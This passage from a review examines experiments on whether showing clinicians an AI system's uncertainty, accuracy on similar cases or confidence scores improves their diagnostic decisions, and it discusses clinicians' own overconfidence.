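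Earlier experiments had mixed results too. Cao and colleagues cite one in which frequencies helped people match their trust to the software's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. In another, any statement of the software's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the task was yes-or-no and the stated accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, tested five ways of describing an AI system's performance in a study of 272 people. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Describing its performance on earlier cases similar to the current one did improve them, especially when the system was confident and wrong. The researchers draw lessons for physicians, but their abstract describes the 272 people only as "participants",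 so the result is not clear evidence about clinicians.

A doctor who knows how often the software was right on similar cases can catch errors that a calibrated confidence doesn't reveal. Suppose software reads an X-ray of a child's injured elbow as "no fracture" with a confidence of 0.95. That confidence is calibrated, because the software is right on 95% of all X-rays with that score, but it was right on only 12 of the last 20 X-rays like this one. That record gives the doctor a good reason to look again. Epistemic uncertainty should also rise for rare kinds of images, but compiling a record of similar cases doesn't require a Bayesian network. It requires past images with known diagnoses and a sensible way to decide which ones are similar, and an accuracy of 60% estimated from only 20 images is itself uncertain.

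The 272 participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. A survey asking users whether an uncertainty display improved their understanding could therefore miss an improvement in their decisions.

*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a University of California, San Francisco trial (NCT07457840), would test two formats on about 100 clinicians at US academic institutions. The university lists it as not yet recruiting, and there are no results. Each participant would assess eight written cases of chest pain or shortness of breath, first without AI and then with it. Four of the eight would come with deliberately misleading predictions.

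One format adds a 95% interval to the predicted probability, so that a 60% risk might appear as 60% with a range from 40% to 78%. The other updates the clinician's own estimate by Bayes' rule. This applies Bayes' rule to the diagnosis, not to the network's weights. The software's output becomes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such an output is among patients with the disease than among those without it:

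$$\text{odds after the AI result} = \text{odds before it} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

If a doctor thinks heart failure is 20% likely, the odds are 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 6 from the software raises them to 1.5, a probability of 60%. The same ratio would take a doctor who started at 50% to 86%. A standard display would give both doctors the same number and leave them to combine it with their own judgement. The calculation is correct only if the software's evidence is new to the doctor, because any symptoms the doctor had already considered would count twice.

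The planners calculated that the trial has an 86% chance of detecting an overall effect of the interval, if the effect is as large as they assumed. A secondary analysis tests whether intervals help most when the prediction is misleading, but detecting such a difference between conditions usually takes more participants. The predictions and intervals are simulated, so a positive result would show that clinicians can use a good interval, but a developer would still have to show that a Bayesian network produces one.

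### Trust and speed compared with correct decisions

Monte Carlo dropout has been tested with physicians, but the test measured only their opinions and speed. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, trained networks to outline infected areas on spinal MRI scans. They made 30 dropout passes with each of five networks and coloured the scan by the entropy at each pixel. In the third of patients with the lowest uncertainty, 2.1% of pixels were wrong, compared with 18.4% in the third with the highest.

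Nine physicians at three levels of seniority then each judged 30 scans, half of them with the uncertainty map and half with only the software's outline:

| | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outline, 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline, 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

All three differences were significant, but none shows that the physicians made better decisions. Physicians rated the outlines as better when they had the map, even though the map doesn't change the outline and the researchers divided the scans at random. This suggests that the display improved their opinion of the software, not just their ability to find its mistakes.

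The increase in trust has the same ambiguity. A useful map would raise trust in good outlines and lower it in bad ones. Ten of the 30 scans had low-quality outlines, but Duan and colleagues report only the average rise, 0.6. That could come from a rise of 0.9 on the 20 better outlines and none on the bad ones, or from a rise of 0.3 on the better outlines and 1.2 on the bad ones, which would be dangerous. On five scans where the software had clearly failed, the map marked the wrong area in four, but the researchers didn't measure whether the physicians noticed. They also had no group that read the scans without AI.

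Review time is just as hard to interpret. The physicians may have worked faster because the map showed them the doubtful areas, or because they looked less carefully at the rest. In the mammogram experiment by Taib and colleagues, radiologists searched the images less thoroughly in the cases where they missed more cancers.

Clinicians' trust can also depend on whether the software agrees with them. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) asked 12 British radiographers with the extra training needed to write diagnostic reports to assess X-rays of arms and hands. The radiographers then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the network, followed by its verdict of normal or abnormal. Neither display showed the network's uncertainty. The radiographers trusted the software more when it agreed with them, and almost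 none would have changed a diagnosis because of it. If this holds generally, clinicians trust software most when it only confirms their own opinion. The study can't show whether changing their diagnoses would have made them more accurate, because the researchers used the radiographers' own majority opinion as the correct answer.

Surveys provide even less direct evidence about clinicians' decisions. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024), in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, surveyed Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, and 47 of 105 replied. About 53% would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and 38% were uncertain. Three quarters said it would help to know what in the image had caused a risk score. Two thirds thought they were competent to judge whether an AI assessment was correct, and some commented that overconfidence in AI was mainly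 a risk for inexperienced colleagues.

That self-assessment looks optimistic, because in an experiment by Taib's group, experienced radiologists who used AI found only 39% of the cancers the software had missed. The Swedish survey is useful for deciding what information to offer radiologists, but it doesn't measure what they would do with it.

### Who benefits from the information

The table sorts the experiments by the people who took part, what they saw and what the researchers measured:

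| Study | Participants | What they saw | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians | Hand-picked predictions withheld | Correct diagnoses and treatments |
| Kim, Bahl and colleagues | Radiologists | Three zones of reliability | Cancers found, false alarms |
| Taib and colleagues | Experienced radiologists | AI suggestions without uncertainty | Cancers found, eye movements |
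| Cao and colleagues | Laypeople | Probability or frequency | Reliance on the software |
| Gurney and colleagues | 272 people, not described as clinicians | Accuracy overall or on similar cases | Quality of decisions |
| Duan and colleagues | Nine physicians | Monte Carlo dropout map | Trust, rated quality, speed |
| Rainey and colleagues | 12 reporting radiographers | Heatmap, then a verdict | Trust, willingness to change a diagnosis |

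None of these experiments clearly measures whether clinicians make correct decisions when shown a Bayesian network's uncertainty. The three-zone study comes closest, but Hall's article doesn't explain how the software classifies predictions as reliable.

Less training seems to make clinicians more vulnerable to wrong advice. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered the diagnostic accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 72% to 51%, and that of physicians from 65% to 59%. Withholding those predictions, known as deferral, raised accuracy to 66% and 63%. Deferral helped the less-trained group more, mainly because the wrong predictions had lowered their accuracy more. Missed diagnoses rose under deferral in both groups, from 32% to 42% among the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and from 41% to 48% among the physicians. The study had too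 few participants to test these differences between groups.

In the spinal tuberculosis study, the uncertainty map raised trust by 0.9 points among residents, 0.7 among attending physicians and 0.4 among associate chief physicians. Each level had only three people, so one unusual physician could have produced this pattern. The study also does not show whether the residents' additional trust was justified, so it is unclear whether they benefited most.

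AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers assessed 100 chest images with advice from a language model. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, and Song and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect readers from explanations that are persuasive but wrong. The association doesn't prove that readers used the model's confidence, because the model may be most confident about easy images, which readers would have got right anyway.

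Expertise protects only partly against the software's mistakes. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists resisted false alarms but were badly affected by missing marks. An expert can examine and reject a wrong mark but has no reason to look where a mark is missing. Familiarity with statistics may have a different effect. Among the laypeople in the skin cancer experiment, those who described themselves as more familiar with probability tended to be more willing to switch to the software's answer, which helps only when the software is right.

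### Clinicians' own overconfidence

Clinicians also misjudge their own accuracy. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in the journal *Radiology* by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam medical centre. In the study, 28 radiologists and 50 other medical professionals, including orthopaedists and paediatricians, judged whether bone X-rays showed a tumour. They made 2,806 decisions on 48 images of varying difficulty. On the hardest images, about 37% of their diagnoses were correct, while their average confidence stayed at about 80%.

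Guessing would score about 50% in a yes-or-no task, so these X-rays misled the participants rather than just leaving them unsure. A harmless feature that looks like a tumour, or a tumour that looks like normal bone, can lead a person to a confident wrong answer, just as it can a network. The gap of 43 percentage points is about twice the ECE of the worst networks on mammograms in Liang's study, but comparing them would be unfair because the ECE covers all test images, while the 43 points come from the hardest ones. If the researchers graded difficulty by how many participants were wrong, selecting the hardest images would also guarantee low accuracy and widen the gap.

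*Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review written for radiology training, found only a weak correlation between physicians' ratings of their own abilities and outside assessments. Overconfidence was more common than underconfidence, particularly among less competent physicians. The review suggests that feedback, greater specialisation and realistic simulation could match physicians' confidence more closely to their ability.

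Overconfident clinicians are less likely to act on a model's warning, because someone who feels 80% sure sees little reason to ask a colleague or order another scan. Overconfidence also makes stated confidence a poor basis for choosing between a clinician and a model. If a clinic accepted the more confident answer whenever the two disagreed, it would choose a doctor who reported 80% confidence over a calibrated network that gave the opposite diagnosis with 70%. On X-rays like the hardest ones in the Haifa study, however, the doctor would be right only 37% of the time. The network might also do worse than 70% on such images, since cases that are hard for people are often hard for software. CoDoC, the referral system in the previous section, avoids this problem because it relies on past accuracy instead of stated confidence.
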